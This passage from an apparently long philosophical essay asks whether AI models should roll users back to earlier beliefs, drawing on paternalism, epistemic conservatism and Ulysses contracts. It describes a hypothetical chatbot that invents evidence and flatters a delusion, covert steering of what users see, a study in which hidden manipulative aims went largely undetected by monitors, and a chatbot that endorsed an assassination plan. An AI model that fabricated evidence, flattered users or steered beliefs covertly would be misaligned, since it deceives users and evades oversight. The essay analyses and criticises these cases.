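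The rule for rollback leaves that classification to the earlier self, who may be badly wrong about whom to trust. A man raised in a sect, for example, may have been taught that outsiders lie. If we had told him at eighteen that talking with outsiders would lead him to lose his faith, he would have said that they would deceive him. He wouldn't have deferred to his later self, so the rule would allow an assistant to restore his faith. The rule works only if the earlier self was a fair judge of sources, and we can't tell whether he was from a snapshot of his credences.

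An earlier self can't reject a change of belief just because it is unwelcome. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a breakthrough. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Briggs concludes that if the scientist expects her later doubts to rest on true evidence that isn't misleading, she should doubt the discovery now. Likewise, a user who expects to learn something uncomfortable about a friend has no grounds for asking an assistant to protect her good opinion of him.

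### Past selves as other people

Hedden thinks it shouldn't matter whether conflicting beliefs belong to one person or to several. He compares Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence, with a conference of physicists who each favour a different one. Only Frank seems irrational. Hedden explains this by the evidence each has, rather than by the natural idea that you have to be consistent with yourself over time but not with other people. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same when he changes his mind.

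According to time-slice rationality, what you ought to believe depends on your state of mind at the moment, and your beliefs at other times count in the same way as other people's. Sarah Moss defended a similar position in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015). Hedden supports his version with a thought experiment about a machine that scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and creates one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller, but we can tell what each copy ought to believe from that copy's evidence without settling the question.

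Instead of Reflection, Hedden proposes that you defer to anyone who, as far as you can tell, has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. That may be your future self, your past self or a weather forecaster. For example, if you believe that ten years ago you thought you were eating cereal, you should now believe that you were. Spohn (2023) adds a backward-looking principle to van Fraassen's forward-looking one and calls the combination the full reflection principle.

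A snapshot then has the same standing as a note from another person, and the woman should judge it by what its writer knew. In week one she didn't know about the night shifts, so she didn't have strictly more evidence than she did in week six. But by week six she had come to believe invented reports, so her earlier self couldn't safely have deferred to her later self either.

A user's earlier belief state is most useful when she has since forgotten something. Suppose the neighbour explained in week two that he put up the camera after a burglary, and by week six she has forgotten this. She knew more about the camera in week two, so an assistant with a record of the conversation should remind her of his explanation. This would give her back the evidence, which is more useful to her than the credence she had at the time.

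Time-slice rationality also removes one objection to rollback, because it doesn't require the woman to keep her current beliefs just because she holds them. But it is a poor test of whether a rollback was a good idea. Hedden considers a man whose prejudice makes him forget all the evidence against a view he likes. Once the prejudice is gone too, Hedden says, the man's belief may be perfectly rational, although he would have been better off with the evidence. Similarly, if a rollback could erase six weeks from the woman's mind, a credence of 0.5 might be rational for her afterwards, because she would have lost whatever evidence she had either way. Her new credence would fit her remaining evidence even if the assistant had erased a true belief.

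Critics find it hard to accept that a person can lose evidence in this way without any failure of rationality. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rational norms apply to processes that take time, and that Hedden's arguments don't undermine them. If that is right, we can fault the way the woman reasoned over six weeks even if her belief fitted her evidence each evening. A rollback wouldn't repair that reasoning, so she would have to go through the evidence again.

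### Keeping what you already believe

Epistemic conservatism is the view that holding a belief is itself some reason to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes three versions. Roderick Chisholm holds that having a belief gives it some justification. Lawrence Sklar makes the more modest claim that you needn't give up a hypothesis merely because you learn of an equally good rival. Gilbert Harman holds that you may keep a belief until you have a special reason to drop it, a principle Doyle built into his program as a standing reason.

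Conservatism mostly counts against a rollback because it favours whatever the person believes now, and in week six she suspects her neighbour of spying. In week one she had no view on the matter, so there was no belief for Chisholm's principle to support.

This protection is weak. Learning that the chatbot invented its evidence is clearly a special reason, so Harman's version no longer covers her. Sklar's version might still cover her if night shifts explain the lights exactly as well as spying does, because she thought of spying first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that finding an equally good explanation you had overlooked should make you wonder whether you read the evidence properly. The doubt grows with each such explanation, and a new baby or insomnia would also explain the lights.

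Memory provides the best argument for conservatism. In *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, Christensen (2000) says he believes that India has more people than the United States but can't remember where he learned it. People have no separate store of evidence, so discarding their beliefs would discard most of what they have learned. In *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, McGrath thinks that conservatism explains better than its rivals why we may rely on such memories, though only in a qualified form. *The virtues of epistemic conservatism* (McCain, 2008) reformulates the view to avoid the standard objections.

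Christensen replies that he should keep his belief about India because he has good reason to think he got it from a reliable source. If he had decided on a whim that his unborn child was a girl, already believing it would give him no reason to go on believing it.

He imagines a "belief-downloader" to separate the two explanations. In his example, he meets a professional ichthyologist at a party. The device would scan both their brains, find a claim about fish on which they disagree, and replace his belief with hers. He has no particular reason to think that any one of his beliefs about fish is wrong, yet it seems rational to switch the device on. He thinks the same holds for anyone even slightly better informed than he is. If merely having a belief counted in its favour, a slight advantage in knowledge shouldn't always be enough to justify replacing it.

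A rollback works like Christensen's belief-downloader, except that the beliefs come from the user's earlier self instead of an ichthyologist. By Christensen's standard, the woman should want to use it only on subjects she used to be better informed about. Her view of what the camera can do may have been sounder before the chatbot told her that the camera records through walls, but she knew less then about the neighbour's working hours. Restoring both beliefs from week one would improve the first but make the second less accurate.

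### Instructions for a later self

The earlier self may also have left instructions. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. Van Fraassen reads this as a story about belief, in which Ulysses knows that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous but expects to think, during the song, that steering there would bring peace and happiness.

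In a psychiatric advance directive, people who are well write down which treatments they would accept or refuse in a future crisis, and sometimes who should decide for them. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, also asks doctors to treat the person even if they object at the time. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008.

Trials of advance planning have given mixed results. In *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (2004), Henderson and colleagues studied 160 people in England. Of those who agreed a plan with their clinicians, 13% later experienced compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of the others. A larger English trial by Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), with 569 people, found almost no difference (18% and 20%). In a French trial of 394 people by Tinland and colleagues (2022), peer workers who had experienced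 mental illness themselves helped patients write directives. Within a year, 27% of those offered this help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the rest.

These trials tested whether planning ahead prevents coercion, so they provide little evidence about what happens when doctors follow a directive against the patient's present wishes. There is better evidence that many patients want the option. Gergel and colleagues, in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), analysed the answers of 565 people with bipolar disorder and found that 82% favoured such directives. Most of those in favour said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. This is the kind of judgement that Briggs's formula requires, and they could base it on earlier episodes.

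Philosophers disagree about whether a person's past wishes may override their present objections. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes people form while competent should govern their care after they develop dementia, even if they now seem content and would be better served by something else. He thought that people have a right to shape their whole lives by their own values. Rebecca Dresser replied that people who write advance directives may badly misjudge what life with dementia would be like, and that doctors owe their care to the patient in front of them.

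Bipolar disorder is an easier case because the person usually recovers between episodes and can then change or revoke the directive. A delusional spiral is similar only if the person comes out of it.

### How far this carries over to belief

The case for binding your later self is strongest when you know from experience how your beliefs go wrong. Someone who has come out of one delusional spiral may recognise how it began, and could reasonably leave instructions for the next time. The woman in week one has no such history, so her instructions would be guesses.

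Doctors can also carry out a treatment directive when the patient objects, for example by giving an injection. An assistant can't give the woman a credence of 0.5, so her instructions can cover only what it says and does. She could ask it to show her an old message, stop discussing the neighbour, or suggest that she ring her sister.

Doctors can also check the conditions in a well-written directive, such as several nights without sleep. A condition like "if I become too sure about the neighbour" is much harder to check, because an assistant can only estimate how sure she is. The assistant would do better to check its own transcript, for example to see whether most of her reasons for suspecting him first appeared in its replies.

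The most important difference is that people have some right to decide what happens to their bodies, and a patient's refusal of a drug can count for that reason alone. But nobody can decide in advance what will turn out to be true, so an instruction to restore a particular credence regardless of the evidence would be a plan to ignore evidence. If the woman finds a photograph of her bedroom on the neighbour's doorstep in week five, her week-one instruction to bring her back to 0.5 is worthless, and she would have said so if asked.

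In week one, she could sensibly write an instruction about sources: "If I become certain of this mainly through talking to you, show me this note and tell me which of my reasons came from you." Six weeks of flattery would trigger the instruction, but the photograph wouldn't. She could also add her estimate of the chance that the assistant would mislead her. If she put it at 30%, she would be telling her later self to lower her confidence to about 80% until she had checked what happened, which she can do without giving up anything she has learned.

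A user's gratitude after an assistant restores her earlier belief would be poor evidence that the assistant had done the right thing. Supporters of Ulysses contracts point out that many patients approve of their treatment once they have recovered. But the user would be just as grateful if the assistant had talked her out of a true belief.

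## Whether restoring beliefs is objectionable paternalism

Suppose the woman with the neighbour left no instructions in week one. In week six, her assistant concludes that she was better off in week one and starts steering her back to the beliefs she held then, without asking her. She is a competent adult who has thought about her neighbour far more than anyone else has, and the assistant would be replacing her judgement with its own. Overriding people's judgement about how to act, for their own good, is called paternalism, and seat belt laws are an example. Epistemic paternalism is interfering with a person's inquiry or beliefs, without their consent, to improve what they believe.

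People could object to such an assistant on any of four grounds. The first is that it disrespects the woman by treating her as a problem to manage rather than someone to reason with, even if the neighbour is innocent. The second is that it may be wrong about the neighbour or about her. The third is that if it keeps repairing her beliefs, she gets less practice at repairing them herself. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, people became worse at judging news without the chatbot's help. The fourth is that whoever runs the assistant gains some control over what its users think.

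Making the assistant more accurate wouldn't resolve all four objections. People would have less reason to fear its mistakes, but they would rely on it more, which would give them even less practice and its operator even more control.

### The case for interfering

Most people already accept some epistemic paternalism. Alvin Goldman, who started the philosophical debate in 1991, took his main example from American courts, where judges keep some kinds of evidence from jurors because it is likely to mislead them. In a passage quoted in Pritchard's *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (2013), Goldman wrote that such rules protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents keep dangerous toys away from children. His other examples include rules against deceptive advertising and health classes that don't give drug pushers equal time.

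Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that asking people first may not work, because we overestimate how well we reason. Each of us can see why other people should use reasoning aids, but not why we should. One example is a health department that requires doctors to use statistical models for diagnosis because doctors trust their own judgement too much. Similarly, the woman in week six would probably turn down help with her belief about the neighbour because she doesn't think anything is wrong with it.

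Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't think that good intentions are enough. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, sets out the two conditions that he considers jointly sufficient:

- Burden of proof: the available evidence suggests that the interference is highly likely to benefit everyone it affects, compared with the alternatives.
- Alignment: the other reasons that bear on the matter, such as moral or practical ones, also favour interfering, or at least don't count against it.

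Belief Versioning fails the first condition, since it often misclassifies users and resists true beliefs as readily as false ones. It probably fails the second too, because it needs a detailed record of people's private suspicions, and their privacy is a reason against keeping one. So even the best-known defence of epistemic paternalism doesn't support using this system on people who haven't agreed to it.

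The courtroom case is also easier to justify than the woman's. Pritchard notes that the rules of evidence mainly benefit defendants, not jurors. The rules are also public, and lawyers for both sides can argue about them before the judge. The woman has no one to contest her assistant's rules for her, and she may not know that it has any.

### What the interferer has to know

Goldman thought that anyone who interferes must be an expert. Croce replies with the example of Professor Everyt Solved, a mathematician who advises a student to work through a solved problem as if it were still open. A week later, having forgotten her advice, she sees him working on the problem and tells him the answer. She means to help and knows the mathematics, but she has no sense of what he needs. An assistant could likewise know everything about surveillance cameras and still be bad at helping someone who is afraid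 of one.

The interferer should also know what else the person believes, because evidence that misleads someone on one question may be what they need on another. Suppose the assistant tries to calm the woman by leaving articles about hidden cameras out of her search results. She is about to rent a holiday flat from a man who has hidden a camera in the bathroom, and one of those articles would have told her where to look.

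Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, considers two reasons for interfering to improve someone's beliefs, and thinks neither works. The first is that better beliefs make people's lives go better. But then the real aim is welfare, and false beliefs are sometimes better for welfare. Doctors have given patients placebos, and governments have exaggerated the dangers of drugs. An assistant that aims at welfare might leave someone with a comforting delusion, or even supply one. The second reason is that better beliefs matter for their own sake, but Bullock finds it implausible that this ever justifies interfering with a competent adult. Some patients would rather not know about their medical condition, and telling them anyway seems wrong even though they would learn something true.

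Pritchard replies, as Croce reports it, that a small violation of someone's autonomy today can give them more freedom and autonomy later. This has some force in the woman's case, since someone in a delusional spiral isn't inquiring very freely, but it supports only interventions that leave her better able to think for herself. Pritchard also argues that we should count other goods besides true belief, such as knowledge. A rollback does badly by that measure because it would give her a credence of 0.5 and no idea why she has it. An explanation of how the assistant had flattered her would help her with this suspicion and the next one.

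### When giving reasons is paternalistic

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is up to them. If so, an assistant can't always avoid paternalism by using only honest arguments. In one of Tsai's examples, a father who wants his daughter to study law instead of philosophy overwhelms her with reasons. Each reason may be a good one, but he gives her no room to make up her own mind. An assistant that answers every mention of the neighbour with nine alternative explanations would be doing much the same.

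Tsai's critics disagree about what the wrong is. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but holds that the wrong is going against the person's will. This second view is easier for an assistant to apply, because the assistant can see that the woman has written "please drop it" even when it can't easily tell whether it is intruding.

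In *Paternalistic persuasion*, Fleisje (2023) found a related problem in video recordings of about 200 consultations at a Norwegian hospital. In ten of them, the patient was reluctant to follow the doctor's advice. One patient, who needed a kidney stone operation, wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded both the needle for a spinal block and being awake during surgery. The doctor was attentive and gave sensible reasons for the spinal block, but she kept arguing until he hesitantly agreed, although he still seemed to prefer the general anaesthetic. Fleisje considers this paternalistic and distinguishes it from convincing a patient, who then wants the treatment.

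Wearing someone down achieves even less when the aim is to change a belief. The kidney patient at least got the treatment his doctor thought best. If the woman types "OK, you're right" just to end the discussion, she still believes her neighbour is spying, and the assistant may wrongly record that it has corrected her.

Saying nothing can be disrespectful too. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) imagines David, a professor about to lecture on vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David wants to show her the evidence but keeps quiet because he decides she can't weigh it. Galley thinks this is paternalistic, and that we have a prima facie duty not to give up on persuading people because we think they can't reason. We should assume instead that they have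 made a mistake. In reply to Tsai, Galley argues that Tsai's examples are paternalistic because of something other than the giving of reasons.

Galley is writing about moral and political disagreements, but the point also applies here. If an assistant changes the subject whenever the neighbour comes up because it has classified the woman as deluded, it is treating her as David treated Rebecca. Silence would be easier to defend if the assistant had no information about the neighbour and the woman hadn't asked for its opinion.

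### Five things the assistant could do

Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, points out that interference comes in degrees. A talkative neighbour who tells you about his day hardly counts, while lying and brainwashing are at the other extreme. She suggests that only intentional and significant interference is epistemic paternalism. Here are five things the assistant could do in week six, roughly from the least interference to the most:

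- Stay silent: it answers her questions and doesn't mention how her view has changed.
- Ask a neutral question, such as "What would you expect to see if he weren't watching you?"
- Show her an earlier statement, such as "In the first week you wrote that you might be imagining this."
- Argue that the evidence doesn't support her belief.
- Covertly change what she sees, for instance by ranking reassuring articles higher and leaving out alarming ones.

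The four complaints apply to these very unevenly:

| | Disrespect | Cost of a mistake | Loss of practice | Operator's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only if it comes from distrust | A false belief may grow | None | Little |
| Neutral question | Little | Small | None, and she may gain some | Some, through the choice of topics |
| Earlier statement | Some, if it is meant to embarrass her | An outdated view may seem authoritative | Little | Some, through the choice of statement |
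| Argument | Some, and more if she has asked it to stop | Larger, but she can answer back | Some, if she comes to rely on it | Considerable, but visible |
| Covert change | Always | Largest, since she can't spot the mistake | Considerable | Greatest |

The question and the earlier statement do best, but the assistant could use either to steer her. It could ask its question only when she is becoming more suspicious, or it could be selective about which of her old messages it shows. A fair reminder would include the message's date, what she has learned since, and any message from the same week that points the other way. This kind of reminder is untested, so we don't know whether it works, but it does little harm.

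Covert change is different in kind from the other four. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) defines manipulation by three conditions: the target's belief changes, the manipulator conceals something, and the manipulator intends the change. None of these conditions requires a false statement. If the assistant's selection of articles changes the woman's mind, it meets all three, even if every article is accurate and her new belief is true.

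Covert steering would also be hard to police. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some talked to a version with a hidden harmful aim, such as making them depend on it emotionally, and others to a version with a hidden benign aim, such as encouraging their independence. Participants rated a relevant belief before and after the conversation. Language models predicted the change from the transcripts moderately well (correlations of 0.3 to 0.5) but systematically underestimated its size. Existing methods for detecting manipulation did worse. The persuasiveness score from one of them correlated at only 0.14 with the size of the change. An auditor who used such methods to search an assistant's chats for covert steering could easily miss how much the steering had affected people.

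Secrecy doesn't seem necessary anyway, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand's conversations about conspiracy theories worked about as well without it.

### Consent, crisis and danger to others

If the woman had asked for this kind of help, for example by turning on a setting that says "tell me if I seem to be talking myself into something", most of the disrespect in reminding her in week six would disappear. But her consent has to be real. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition of epistemic paternalism requires only that the interferer doesn't consult the person, and Jackson objects that someone could consult you, hear you say no, and interfere anyway. Getting her consent through a clause deep in the terms of service would be no better. She should also be able to turn the setting off, unless perhaps she has made an advance arrangement like those some psychiatric patients make.

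Consent could make some covert filtering acceptable, since people install software that hides gambling sites from them. The user would know that the filter existed, but not what it had removed. However, her consent wouldn't make the assistant more accurate, and it would give the operator more power over her.

A crisis also weakens the complaint about disrespect. Bullock calls paternalism "soft" when the person can't make competent decisions about their own inquiry, as with young children at school, and "hard" when they can. If the woman hasn't slept for four nights and hears her neighbour's voice in the radiator, interfering with her may be soft paternalism. But an assistant can't judge anyone's competence well from text. It should help her reach a doctor or a friend, whom she needs more than a lower credence.

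Covert methods would be especially dangerous at this point. If a woman who thinks she is being watched discovered that her assistant had been secretly monitoring her beliefs and editing what she reads, her fear would be partly confirmed, and she would have little reason to believe the assistant afterward.

If she starts planning to hurt the neighbour, the reason to intervene is his safety, so the question is no longer only about paternalism. Brännström and colleagues discuss the real case of a man who told a chatbot he thought his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It answered, "That's very wise." He later received a nine-year sentence for the attempt. A chatbot should refuse to encourage such a plan, and protecting the victim could justify alerting someone. But that doesn't mean an assistant may rewrite a person's beliefs whenever they might be dangerous, since many people suspect their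 neighbours of something and never harm them.

### When the assistant caused the belief

In the woman's case, the assistant has already interfered by making up the claim about the camera and encouraging her suspicion for six weeks. Correcting this is more like repairing damage than paternalism. A pharmacist who has written the wrong dose on a label should ring the customer, even if the customer hasn't asked for advice.

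A correction doesn't restrict her inquiry either. It gives her information that she needs for it and can't get any other way. Silence was the least intrusive option when the belief was entirely her own, but here it would leave her relying on something the assistant made up.

The assistant owes her a full account of its own part, including any observations it left out, rather than a return to her credence in week one. She may not want to go over it all again, and the assistant should respect that. But it should first tell her plainly that there is something to correct, since she can't decide whether to hear about a mistake she doesn't know exists.

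The duty presumably belongs to the company behind the assistant, and replacing the software wouldn't end it. Car makers write to the owners of faulty cars even after the model is discontinued. The neighbour has a claim too, because the assistant has been telling the woman false things about him. The company can hardly write to him without revealing what she said in private, so the best it can do for him is correct what she believes about him.

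### Protectors with a manipulator's powers

Some people who work on AI safety think the greater danger is leaving people without help. As AI systems get better at persuasion, they might tailor messages to a person's particular weaknesses, and ordinary good sense may not protect her. One proposal is a personal AI that shares its user's values and screens everything that reaches her for manipulation. A more ambitious proposal is an AI that corrects people's reasoning errors, using a theory of good reasoning that nearly everyone could accept.

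A system that can recognise what would mislead a user also has the information needed to mislead her. An accurate simulation of how people respond to AI would help a company avoid harming its users, or help a less scrupulous one exploit them. A theory of good reasoning may not provide a neutral standard either, since many people will reject any theory that counts against their religion or politics.

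An assistant that protects the user differs from one that manipulates her mostly in whether she can check on it. She should be able to see what it has blocked, switch it off, and ask a system from another company for a second opinion. Screening other people's messages is also easier to justify than changing beliefs she already has, because she can still look at a blocked message and decide that the filter was wrong.

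### Who decides what counts as healthy

Beaumaster and Schrater recognise that an operator could misuse their system by applying friction selectively to conclusions it finds inconvenient, or by defining a healthy belief state to suit itself. They present it as an advantage that the system can wrap around any chatbot and doesn't need access to the underlying model. But this also means that any company building an app on somebody else's model could add the system.

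Misuse would require very little change to the design. The system reacts only when the user's credence in one particular answer is rising, so whoever chooses that answer also chooses the direction in which it pushes. Suppose an insurer runs the chatbot, and a customer wants to know whether the insurer was wrong to reject her claim. The insurer sets the system to watch for rising confidence that it was. As in the simulations, each piece of supporting evidence multiplies her odds by 1.5:

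| After ten pieces of evidence | Her credence that the insurer was wrong |
|---|---|
| All supporting her, no friction | 0.98 |
| All supporting her, friction of 0.3 after each | 0.69 |
| All against her | 0.02 |

With friction after every piece of supporting evidence, her credence can't rise above 0.69 however much supporting evidence she sees, while evidence against her has its full effect. A real chatbot can't set her credence by formula, but it could add a doubt to every answer that favours her and to none of the others. The insurer could truthfully say that it was protecting customers from overconfidence.

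Motives are often mixed even in more innocent cases. Jackson observes that purely epistemic paternalism is rare, because we usually care about people's beliefs for the sake of something else. We want jurors to get the facts right so that courts free the innocent and convict the guilty. A company that calms an agitated user may be helping her, but it is also protecting itself from bad publicity.

Beaumaster and Schrater recommend transparency requirements, including telling users that the system is monitoring how their beliefs change. That would be a start, but the insurer could comply with one line at the top of the chat window. The customer would also need to know what the system counts as healthy and when it has intervened. Outsiders could test for bias by giving the chatbot two matching conversations, one in which a customer grows confident that the insurer was wrong and one in which she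 grows confident that it was right. The system in the paper would fail this test as it stands, because it would intervene only in the first.

### Developers' rules and the law

The leading developers' published rules are closer to open argument than to rollback. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not flatter users or steer them towards an agenda by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. A revision in October 2025 added guidance on delusions and mania, which says a model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should protect users' ability to reason for themselves and change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing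 as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Under either document, an assistant could ask the woman a question, show her an old message or tell her that it disagrees. Secretly changing what she sees would violate both.

The European Union's AI Act covers less. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. According to the Act's preamble, these bans shouldn't affect lawful medical practices such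 as psychological treatment, for example where the patient has explicitly consented.

The insurer might well break this law if its chatbot led a customer to drop a valid claim that she couldn't afford to lose. An assistant that secretly led the woman to give up her suspicion probably wouldn't break it, because a change of belief isn't a harmful decision. It could if the neighbour really was spying on her and she stopped closing her curtains.
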